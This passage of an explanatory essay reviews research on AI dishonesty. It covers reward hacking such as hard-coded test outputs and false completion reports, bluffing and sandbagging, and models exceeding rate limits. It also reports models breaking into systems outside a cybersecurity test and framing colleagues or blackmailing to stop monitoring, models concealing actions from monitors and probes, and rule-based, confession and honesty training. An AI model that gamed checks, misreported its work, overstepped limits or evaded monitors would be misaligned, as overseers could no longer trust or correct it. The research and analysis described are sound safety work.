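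The researchers looked for the cause in Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers according to learned human preferences. They gave it pairs of responses to the same document, one faithful and one not. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested subjects and 78.6% on safety topics, but only 50.0% on dangerous health claims. When the documents contained false claims, such as the one about the Sun, it scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of pairs. Rewarding true statements can therefore also reward misreporting a source that is false. The evidence is mixed, because the researchers found no significant preference either way on safety topics when they used summaries written by models instead of ones made from templates.

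The researchers had more success when they changed what preference training rewarded. They trained the imitation-trained version of Tulu-3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer faithfully summarized a document containing a false claim. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the standard version. On safety topics, it summarized 85.0% of such documents faithfully, compared with 55.2% for the standard version. The researchers didn't check whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.

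These results support a position between blaming a filter and blaming a dishonest model. Safety examples probably increased misleading output by changing the model's weights, with no classifier running. But their effect was modest in this experiment, and a model trained without them still misreported many of the same documents.

### Whether a silent change is deception

Suppose the parent pastes in an article from a gardening website that says castor beans are safe to eat, and asks what the article says. The chatbot replies that the article warns against eating them. The parent now correctly believes that castor beans are unsafe, but wrongly believes that the article said so, and may trust the same website about the next plant. This is deception by the definition used here. Openly warning the parent that the article is wrong would have protected the child just as well.

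Such a summary might still be a misreading rather than a lie. Zahraei and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also asked the models to copy each document's conclusion almost word for word. The 70-billion-weight Tulu-3 model had a gap of 31.2 points when it summarised and 35.1 when it answered a question about the document, but only 2.5 when it copied. It could evidently find and reproduce the claim. This resembles MASK's comparison of pressured and neutral answers. But a model can copy a sentence without understanding it, so the comparison doesn't prove the model lied. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points on the copying task.

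When the researchers asked models to reason before summarising, GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style without mentioning that it was changing the claim. The models almost never misreported the claim after deciding in their reasoning to report it faithfully. There is little sign of a plan to deceive, though the definition doesn't require one.

The scoring is a larger problem. Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, labelled all the summaries. Its judgments of faithfulness matched the majority of five human raters on all 100 summaries checked, but that is a small sample. The standard was also strict. If a document said a study "confirmed" a finding and the summary said "claims", the summary counted as unfaithful, although a careful editor might prefer the weaker word. The gap counts such a summary the same as a complete reversal. Some of the 7.5-point improvement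 could therefore come from less hedging rather than less deception.

A separate Tulu-3 model with 8 billion weights was trained without safety data and went through only the imitation stage. It silently reversed 6.2% of the claims on safety topics, compared with 10.1% for the equivalent model trained with safety data. The difference, about 15 documents out of 386, is in the expected direction but too small to settle whether safety data contributes to the reversals.

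Silent reversals were also very rare when seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a summary directly, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts. But only two of the 4,592 responses, including those where the model reasoned first, silently reversed a claim. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim. The posts were shorter than the test documents and made their claims less forcefully, so the high reversal rates may apply mainly to false claims presented as authoritative research.

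An explicit instruction to report only what the document said raised GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of conflicting documents from 78.6% to 96.1%. The same instruction lowered Gemma-3 12B's share from 86.7% to 80.1%. Without it, Gemma had often accurately reported a document's false claim and added a separate warning. The instruction banned the model's own comments, so it also stopped these honest warnings.

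The experiment that removed safety examples used only models with 8 billion weights. In several families, larger models had larger gaps, such as 26.1 points for Llama-3.1 70B against 7.2 for the 8B version. Safety examples could account for a larger or smaller part of the gap in a commercial model, and its developer would have to repeat the training without them to find out.

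## Dishonesty learned from automatically scored tasks

If human raters reward convincing falsehoods, automatic checks might work better, because the model's description of a computer program doesn't affect whether the program passes its tests. But most checks examine only the final result, which leaves room for reward hacking.

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the only test is that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A model can earn full marks by hard-coding the answer, so that the function returns [1, 2, 3] whenever it receives [3, 1, 2] without sorting anything. It can also make the program exit with a success signal before the test runs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on coding problems where both tricks worked. In the runs where the model learned the tricks, it was using them on almost every problem by the end. Anyone who received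 such a function would assume it worked, so the submission is deceptive even if the model never writes a false sentence.

Scoring a model on its own report can directly reward false claims of completion. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, with the score based on these published reports. During training, the score rose almost to its maximum while the amount of real repair fell.

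In another of Shen's tasks, the score measured real work, but the model was allowed only a limited number of requests to an outside service. Training increased both the useful work and the unauthorised requests. This is rule-breaking rather than deception, though someone who looked only at the output would see a model getting better at its job. Shen designed these tasks so that the model could finish them within the rules but score higher by breaking them. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking in this way, after 128 updates the model raised its score by breaking the rules in 97.9% of attempts on one task.

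Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty for any recorded violation. In theory, this works if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. If the best honest strategy earns 0.6 and the best shortcut earns 0.9, the penalty must be more than 0.3. On 32 new tasks, the model trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task score alone. But the penalty requires a reliable record of violations, which a test of the final result doesn't provide.

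### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use this asymmetry to predict when training will teach a model to bluff. They show a model a short Python function and ask whether it is correct. The model can answer "correct" without giving evidence, or it can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which software then checks. One of their functions should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but subtracts 2 from n instead of 1. A valid counterexample is a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, for which the function returns 7 instead of 9.

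The reward pays b for the answer "correct", r for a counterexample that works, and nothing for one that fails. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work before training. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff always earns b, so honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1.

The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For illustration, suppose r is 1, p is 0.7 and b is 0.8, and a group of eight answers has four bluffs and four attempts. The expected average is 0.75. Each bluff scores 0.05 above that and each attempt scores on average 0.05 below it, so training makes bluffing more likely.

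This comparison ignores the programs that really are correct. Training teaches the model to say "correct" about those, and the habit carries over to buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b).

| Symbol | Meaning in the code task |
|---|---|
| p̃ | The success rate of counterexamples, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers |
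| Wₜ | How undecided the model is about the buggy programs, in total |
| Wₒ | How undecided it is about the correct programs, in total |
| c | How much less "buggy" earns than "correct" on a correct program, on average |
| s | How strongly training on one kind of program changes answers about the other kind, compared with the effect of buggy programs on each other |

Indecision is measured as the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs, where h is the probability that the model answers "buggy". Each term is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same one. In the code task, c equals b. If s were 1 and the model were equally undecided about both kinds of program, κ would be 1, and honest attempts would have to earn twice as much as bluffs before honesty rose. The two code models came close to this, with 1 + κ between 1.9 and 2.0. As a model settles on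 the right answer for the correct programs, Wₒ shrinks and κ falls, leaving only the comparison of pr with b. The derivation assumes small training steps and uses averages in place of the influence of individual programs on each other.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for the answer "derivable" without a valid proof. In mathematics, the guaranteed reward was for "I don't know", so the failure there was a false claim of ignorance.

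They defined honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, or the equivalent in the other tasks. A training run "survived" if it ended at 60% or more and "collapsed" if it ended at 20% or less. The table gives the nearest tested values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or survived. Some models had first gone through "sharpening", training that rewarded only answers with valid proof.

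| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-step, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-step, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

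No run above the threshold of 1 ended in collapse, even though the researchers hadn't fitted that threshold to any data. The test is weaker for code, because the tested values are far apart and each result comes from a single run.

Honesty survived in some runs where the ratio was slightly below 1. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only counterexamples or proofs that work, so the remaining attempts get better. If their success rate, p, rises enough before the attempts disappear, honesty recovers. To test this, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model had no reason to improve its attempts. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker and ended between survival and collapse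 in two, while it collapsed in all nine lottery runs. On the two-step logic task at a ratio of 0.95, training with the checker raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07.

They also built a model of this race and recorded its predictions before finishing a new set of runs on the three-step task, at a ratio of 0.92. They predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs survived, and the lottery runs collapsed. This is a weak test of the survival odds, because three failures were the most likely outcome and the simple threshold also predicts failure. A more informative test is the prediction that the checker runs would still be more honest than the lottery runs. The checker runs ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery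 runs.

The full condition explains two other results. Just above the threshold, honesty fell before it recovered, because κ was still large. On two-step logic, it fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. On code, it fell almost to zero. When the researchers removed the correct programs from the coder's training, honesty no longer fell, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

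Rewarding the answer "buggy" too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. A ratio of 2 caused little lasting change. The researchers had calculated from measurements taken before training that the damage would begin at about 2.2. A developer who keeps raising the reward for finding faults will therefore eventually get a model that reports faults that don't exist.

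A developer can measure p before training and set the rewards accordingly. Bottman and Oblomkov also suggest giving honest attempts a large reward at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the three-step task, models trained on this schedule ended at 78% to 82% honesty, at a reward level where models trained without it ended at 20% to 47%. Nobody has yet shown that the formula works for large commercial models or open-ended questions.

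### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls buggy programs correct may no longer distinguish them from correct ones, in which case its answers would be errors rather than lies. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the two-step logic task, using a probe of the model's activations that they trained before the reinforcement learning and then left unchanged. In ten collapsed models, whose answers no longer separated true cases of "derivable" from false ones, the probe still did so with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

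However, the scores for the false cases had all moved towards "derivable". With its original threshold, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, the same answer the models now gave. The researchers call the behaviour bluffing because the probe's scores still separate true cases from false ones. But the shift is also consistent with training having partly changed the models' internal representation of whether a case is derivable, along with their answers. A monitoring probe with a threshold set before training would have missed most of the bluffs.

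Developers might instead use a probe during training and subtract points whenever it detects deception. The model could then score higher by hacking less, but also by hacking with activations that the probe misses or by surrounding the hack with text that the probe classifies as honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, maps where training with probes leads to honesty and where it leads to concealment. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary, a task-specific probe still separated hacked code from honest code when researchers refitted it to the trained model, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

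Bottman and Oblomkov also cite Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when training used its score as a reward, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. Without that gradient, training couldn't directly calculate which changes to the activations would lower the score. These results suggest keeping some probes out of training altogether and rechecking their thresholds on the finished model.

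### From rationalised hacks to acknowledged ones

Reward hacking can also change during training from something like a mistake into something like a lie. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed this change in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. They trained it on about 3,200 programming problems, using incomplete tests with three loopholes. One loophole was that the tests accepted an object that Python treats as equal to anything. The model saw only the problem statement, with no description of the tests or loopholes. A separate, complete set of tests checked whether its programs worked.

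The model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its programs were hacks, which passed nearly all the incomplete tests and almost none of the complete ones.

The researchers showed the model the same hacked programs at several points in training and recorded its reasoning about them. At step 40, it treated 82% of them as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. In one example from late in training, the model reasoned that a program didn't sort anything but would pass the tests, and decided to submit it. Submitting such a program early in training might be a mistake, but in this later case the model presents as finished a program it has identified as a failure.

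Beigi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether a program was right, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Good answers to all three questions became common about 40 steps before the model began hacking frequently. The direct questions revealed knowledge of loopholes that was missing from the chain of thought in about a third of cases.

Fixing the tests suppressed the behaviour without removing this knowledge. When the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the direct questions hardly changed. After 80 steps they switched back to the faulty tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to develop the first time. A company could therefore stop the visible hacking and still have a model that quickly resumes it when trained with a faulty reward.

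### Whether hacking spreads to lying elsewhere

The parent isn't asking the chatbot to write code, so the hacking matters to them only if it makes the model less honest in other conversations. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, found that this can happen after a model merely imitates examples of hacking on harmless tasks.

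Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's actual training. The researchers told the model about ways to hack the tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its earlier training. After learning to hack, the model faked agreement with its training goals, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Because outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, two groups have tried to reproduce the result with open models.

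In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. In one version of the experiment, they described three hacks in the prompt but told the model not to use them. In the other, they trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks. For comparison, they trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled.

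In the test closest to lying, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by fabricating a compliance violation and blaming it on a human colleague. The table gives results for runs in which the model learned to hack. The first three rows are the runs that Golechha and colleagues picked out for the most extreme misalignment in the prompted version. The average covers six tests.

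| Model and source of information about hacks | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |

The run that reached 65% on one test averaged 12.8% across all six, so the effect varied widely between tests. The Olmo 7B model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned, which makes it less certain that hacking caused the rest of the misalignment. In the prompted version, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, differed little from its no-hack control. Golechha and colleagues conclude that models hacked consistently but that misalignment varied.

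Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the hacks in the system prompt. Their controls were models trained on a repaired version of the environment. They tested the models with simulated conversations, a version of the trading scenario, and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Unprompted deception of the user is one of the ten parts of their overall score. Misalignment rose as models began to hack, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

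The control makes this good evidence that hacking, rather than just more training, caused the change. But the overall score also covers blackmail, cooperation with misuse and conduct that a judge found merely disappointing, so it does not measure the rate of lying. The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Beigi and colleagues compared saved copies of their model and found that the better a copy was at recognising loopholes, the more misaligned answers it gave to questions unrelated to code. Loophole recognition explained 77% of the variation in misalignment and started rising about 45 steps earlier. They think this order makes a shared trend over time a less likely explanation, but one result of training can appear before another without causing it. Their measure of misalignment also doesn't give a separate rate for deception.

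### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Researchers can limit the spread to other behaviour by changing only the system prompt during training so that it permits the hack, a method called inoculation prompting. One of the prompts that Jose and Stastny used read, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Their model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same effect at Anthropic, where inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

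Training apparently strengthens both the action it rewards and other traits that would make that action likely in that context. If it strengthened only the action, one sentence in the prompt shouldn't make this difference, because the model hacks in both cases. Jose and Stastny suggest that text from pretraining has already linked reward hacking with bad conduct in general. A hack without permission fits an assistant that cheats and might also lie about other things, while a permitted hack fits one that follows instructions.

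*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes the unusual prompt as a trigger for the bad behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't appear in normal use, where the prompt is absent. If the prompt has changed the meaning of the hack, the model should remain honest elsewhere even when the prompt returns, whereas if the prompt is only a trigger, bringing it back or using a similar one might also bring back the wider misconduct. A company that relied on the method would want to test this before releasing the model.

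The permission also has to come at the right time. Jose and Stastny tried to give it in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described hacking favorably and maintained that view in debate, but its statements poorly predicted how learning to hack would change it. After it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents and scored worse on all ten parts of the test, including deception of users.

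Documents did have an effect in another experiment, where they linked reward hacking with an approach to ethics that judges actions by their consequences. The model took that approach more often after it learned to hack. The researchers think documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, but they tested only one model and one set of coding problems.

Inoculation prompting hasn't worked everywhere. In Golechha and colleagues' replication, a prompt asking the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment. They agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error margins make this result hard to interpret. Even where the method works, the model still hacks, so users may receive code that passes its tests but does nothing useful.

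### Cheating by released models

Commercial models also cheat when no experimenter has trained them to. On 21 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limit how it may do so. AISI counted any attempt to take a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. Every model it tested sometimes made such an attempt, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

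The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

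The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked them afterwards about forbidden or suspicious actions, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be misunderstanding, since models often acknowledged an action but called it permitted. AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive.

The chain of thought also did not always show what a model was doing. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Opus 4.7, which decides for each action how much reasoning to write, wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases. Golechha and colleagues found that models they trained sometimes worked on a real solution in the chain of thought and then submitted a hack. This happened more often when the penalty for drifting from the original model was stronger.

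AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that the details of each model's training matter more, which is plausible. The study shows that released models cheat and often fail to report it, but it doesn't show which stage of training taught them to, because AISI didn't compare copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning.

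### How far the experiments resemble ordinary training

Researchers built most of these environments to produce hacking. Jose and Stastny changed the tests so that a correct program would fail, and told the model how to hack them. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproven answers, and the same logic models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest when they rewarded only proven ones. Golechha and colleagues mostly measured misalignment just after hacking peaked. Even Anthropic's study, which used real training tasks, first gave the model information about the hacks. A company that finds and fixes the loopholes in its training tasks should see much less of this behavior.

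The objection is weaker for hacking itself. Beigi and colleagues' model found the loopholes without any hints. Rule-breaking became almost universal on one of Shen's tasks when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded it. AISI's results also show that commercial training leaves a tendency to cheat, although the models it tested cheated in only 8% to 14% of runs.

It is a stronger objection to the claim that hacking makes a model lie about unrelated things. The open models showed this effect unevenly, after far more hacking than anyone has reported in ordinary training, and permission to hack in the prompt could prevent it. We also can't tell from outside how often commercial models hack during training or what their prompts say when they do. Jose and Stastny note that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, explicitly includes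 inoculation prompting.

A company could measure the effect on its own chatbot by training one copy on its usual mix of tasks and another on the same mix with the known loopholes fixed. It could then ask both copies ordinary questions, including the parent's question about castor beans, and count how often each copy's answers contradict what it says under neutral questioning.

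## What honesty training changes

Fixing the loopholes in training tasks would remove one suspected cause of dishonesty. Developers can also train a model directly to be honest without fixing the causes. If changing only the weights makes the model mislead people less often, the old weights were contributing to the deception.

Fixing a fault through training doesn't show what caused it. Training the hypothetical health assistant to disregard its instructions to keep users calm would remove most of its false claims, but someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the system prompt hadn't contributed to those claims.

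### Rules against covert action

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on training two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Scheming is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

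Researchers used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. One rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to treat any contrary instruction as a violation, to report violations, and to refuse and escalate if it can't comply with the rules.

The training covered a narrow set of situations that tempt a model to break rules secretly. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently. They checked for behaviors such as sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The table combines the main results with figures from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) on how often the models' reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested.

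| Share of runs, before → after training | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Explicit mention of being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

After the training, covert actions became about 30 times rarer. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and this awareness affects how they behave. In one test, o3 was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it was caught sandbagging, and then had to grade a transcript of itself doing so. It sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had correctly worked out that it was being tested. In rare cases it believed the claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately gave a false grade.

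The researchers confirmed the effect by editing o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and rarer when they added it.

The table's figures give a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could come from models recognising that they were being tested. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of runs. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, this would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, so test recognition could explain most of the fall. The calculation assumes both rows cover the same mix of runs, and it misses cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

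OpenAI also tried the training on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, including ones in which the model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Changing the model's weights in this way reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2% of conversations. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the covert action rates, and it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. Realistic conversations look less like tests, which could be part of the reason. This is probably the more useful result for someone investigating a deployed chatbot.

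Another experiment shows why a remedy's success is weak evidence about the original cause. The researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which also made it more likely to act covertly in unrelated tasks. The anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the hidden goal, although further probing still found cases where the model pursued it. The same training also worked on the ordinary o3 and o4-mini, whose covert actions nobody had deliberately created, so its success doesn't show whether misbehaviour was deliberately trained in.

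The improvement mostly lasted. After more training on coding and other skills, o4-mini's rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo Research noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. The trained models still sometimes acted covertly, either without considering the rules or despite considering them. Very occasionally, a model made up a new rule or badly misrepresented an existing one.

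### A separate reward for confessing

A model's account of its own behaviour is usually unreliable, as the experiments on introspection and explanations showed, but developers can train it to give a better one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. When a system message asks for a confession, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

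During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a difficult programming task to explain why a model might cheat and then admit it. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. Even if the model could trick the confession's judge half the time by denying that it cheated, an honest admission would earn more reward as long as the judge accepted it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show how it beat the test.

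The reward for honesty has to be separate from the reward for the answer, or the model could earn more by denying that it cheated. If each reward is worth one point and the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions, a model that cheats and admits it earns an average of 0.5 points for the answer and 0.9 for the admission, or 1.4 in total. If it cheats and denies it, it earns 0.5 for the answer and 0.5 for the denial, or 1.0 in total. If the model lost its answer reward by admitting it, it would earn only 0.9, less than the 1.0 for denying it.

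OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", and the judge accepted such labels even when the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it had not met the requirement.

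As training with this judge continued, the model learned to fool it more often in the main answer. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them, until the model was admitting nearly all of its failures. The false labels came from weights that training had shaped to satisfy a faulty reward. They were more than mistakes, because the model contradicted them, using the same weights, when a different reward applied.

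On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, not just of violations, it doesn't measure how likely the model is to confess after breaking its instructions. If the model had broken them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

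Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became significantly more likely to report the behaviour as a failure instead of responding that it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but a developer who read only the confession could mistake deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability.

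According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at revealing lies than honest mistakes. If a chatbot had wrongly learned that castor beans are harmless, it could tell the parent so and then sincerely report that it had done nothing wrong. Confessions also don't prevent false answers. A health assistant that knew the beans were poisonous might admit its lie to the developer, but the parent would still have read the false reassurance.

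Because a confession follows a fixed format, it can miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues think a chain of thought is more likely to reveal these, though confessions work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, raises a more basic problem. An admission is easy to check because it points to the fault, but a claim that everything is fine can be as hard to check as the original answer. The commenter expects the method to work while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, and to help much less once they are good at it. In the example above, a model would get more reward for a denial that the judge accepted 95% of the time than for an admission that it accepted 90%. OpenAI's results so far fit the more hopeful view,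 but they come from a small-scale experiment with a 2025 model.

### Honesty training on models known to lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compared a wider range of methods in five situations where the researchers already knew the models to be dishonest. Two of these involved the released version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. One used MASK, which puts the model under pressure to lie. The other used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly when the user revealed a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's Wi-Fi password.

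The other three used models trained for the purpose. One followed instructions written in a simple code but denied knowing about them. Another did worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. The third, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, had a hidden goal of exploiting the preferences of reward models. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong and gave false explanations when asked why.

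Wang and colleagues didn't let any method use correct answers or examples of honesty from these five situations. So if a model started answering a question correctly, it couldn't have learned that answer from the honesty training.

The researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that encouraged deception and trained the models on honest responses to them. One prompt told an automotive adviser to play down serious faults. In some training examples, the user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and the model says it does. In others, the model has already told a driver with grinding brakes that the car is safe, then admits this was dishonest when the driver asks. The examples were unrelated to the five situations, apart from some resemblance to MASK.

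Honesty training raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also gave the trained model a prompt describing a mode in which it would produce only honest text. This combination reached about 80% or more on MASK, on the questions with a harmful purpose, and on the coded instructions. For the model with the password, the best result recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest to uncover, and honesty training reached 36% there, compared with 10% from prompting alone.

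Wang and colleagues tested whether further training of any kind would weaken the three models' artificial habit of lying. As a control, they trained copies on computer code, ordinary instructions and text from the web. This improved honesty clearly less than training on honesty examples did, so the content of the training mattered.

The starting average of 27% doesn't describe ordinary use. For the questions with a harmful purpose, the researchers kept only those that Claude answered wrongly, so its initial honesty rate on these was zero by design. They also made each reply begin with an opening parenthesis, because Claude would otherwise often refuse. This suggests one way caution might lead to falsehood. A model that has learned not to help a thief may give a wrong answer if it can't refuse. More honesty would then also mean giving the thief the right answer, and Wang and colleagues take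 no position on which answer is preferable.

It is also unclear whether the specially trained models were really lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to lie. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it stated. The model may have come to believe the false statement, or it may produce the statement by reflex. Wang and colleagues have the same doubt about their model with the password. When they had it write the user's next message, that message contained an admission of error after 77% of the wrong solutions but also after 40% of the correct ones.

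Part of this problem doesn't apply to the censored Chinese models, because researchers didn't train them to lie for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues tried similar methods on these models in 2026, which is the closest thing so far to a replication. Their honesty retraining worked, which is evidence that the method isn't limited to artificial lies, though prompting the models to be honest was less reliable.

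Wang and colleagues also tried to give a model a separate honest persona while leaving its usual assistant persona unchanged, but the model still sometimes lied as the honest persona. Training that persona also made the usual assistant, which shares the same weights, more honest.

### From one Claude version to the next

Developers don't usually publish copies of a model that differ only in their honesty training, but they do compare successive versions. These comparisons can show whether a tendency to mislead depends on the weights, but they can't isolate why it changed, because the versions differ in many ways.

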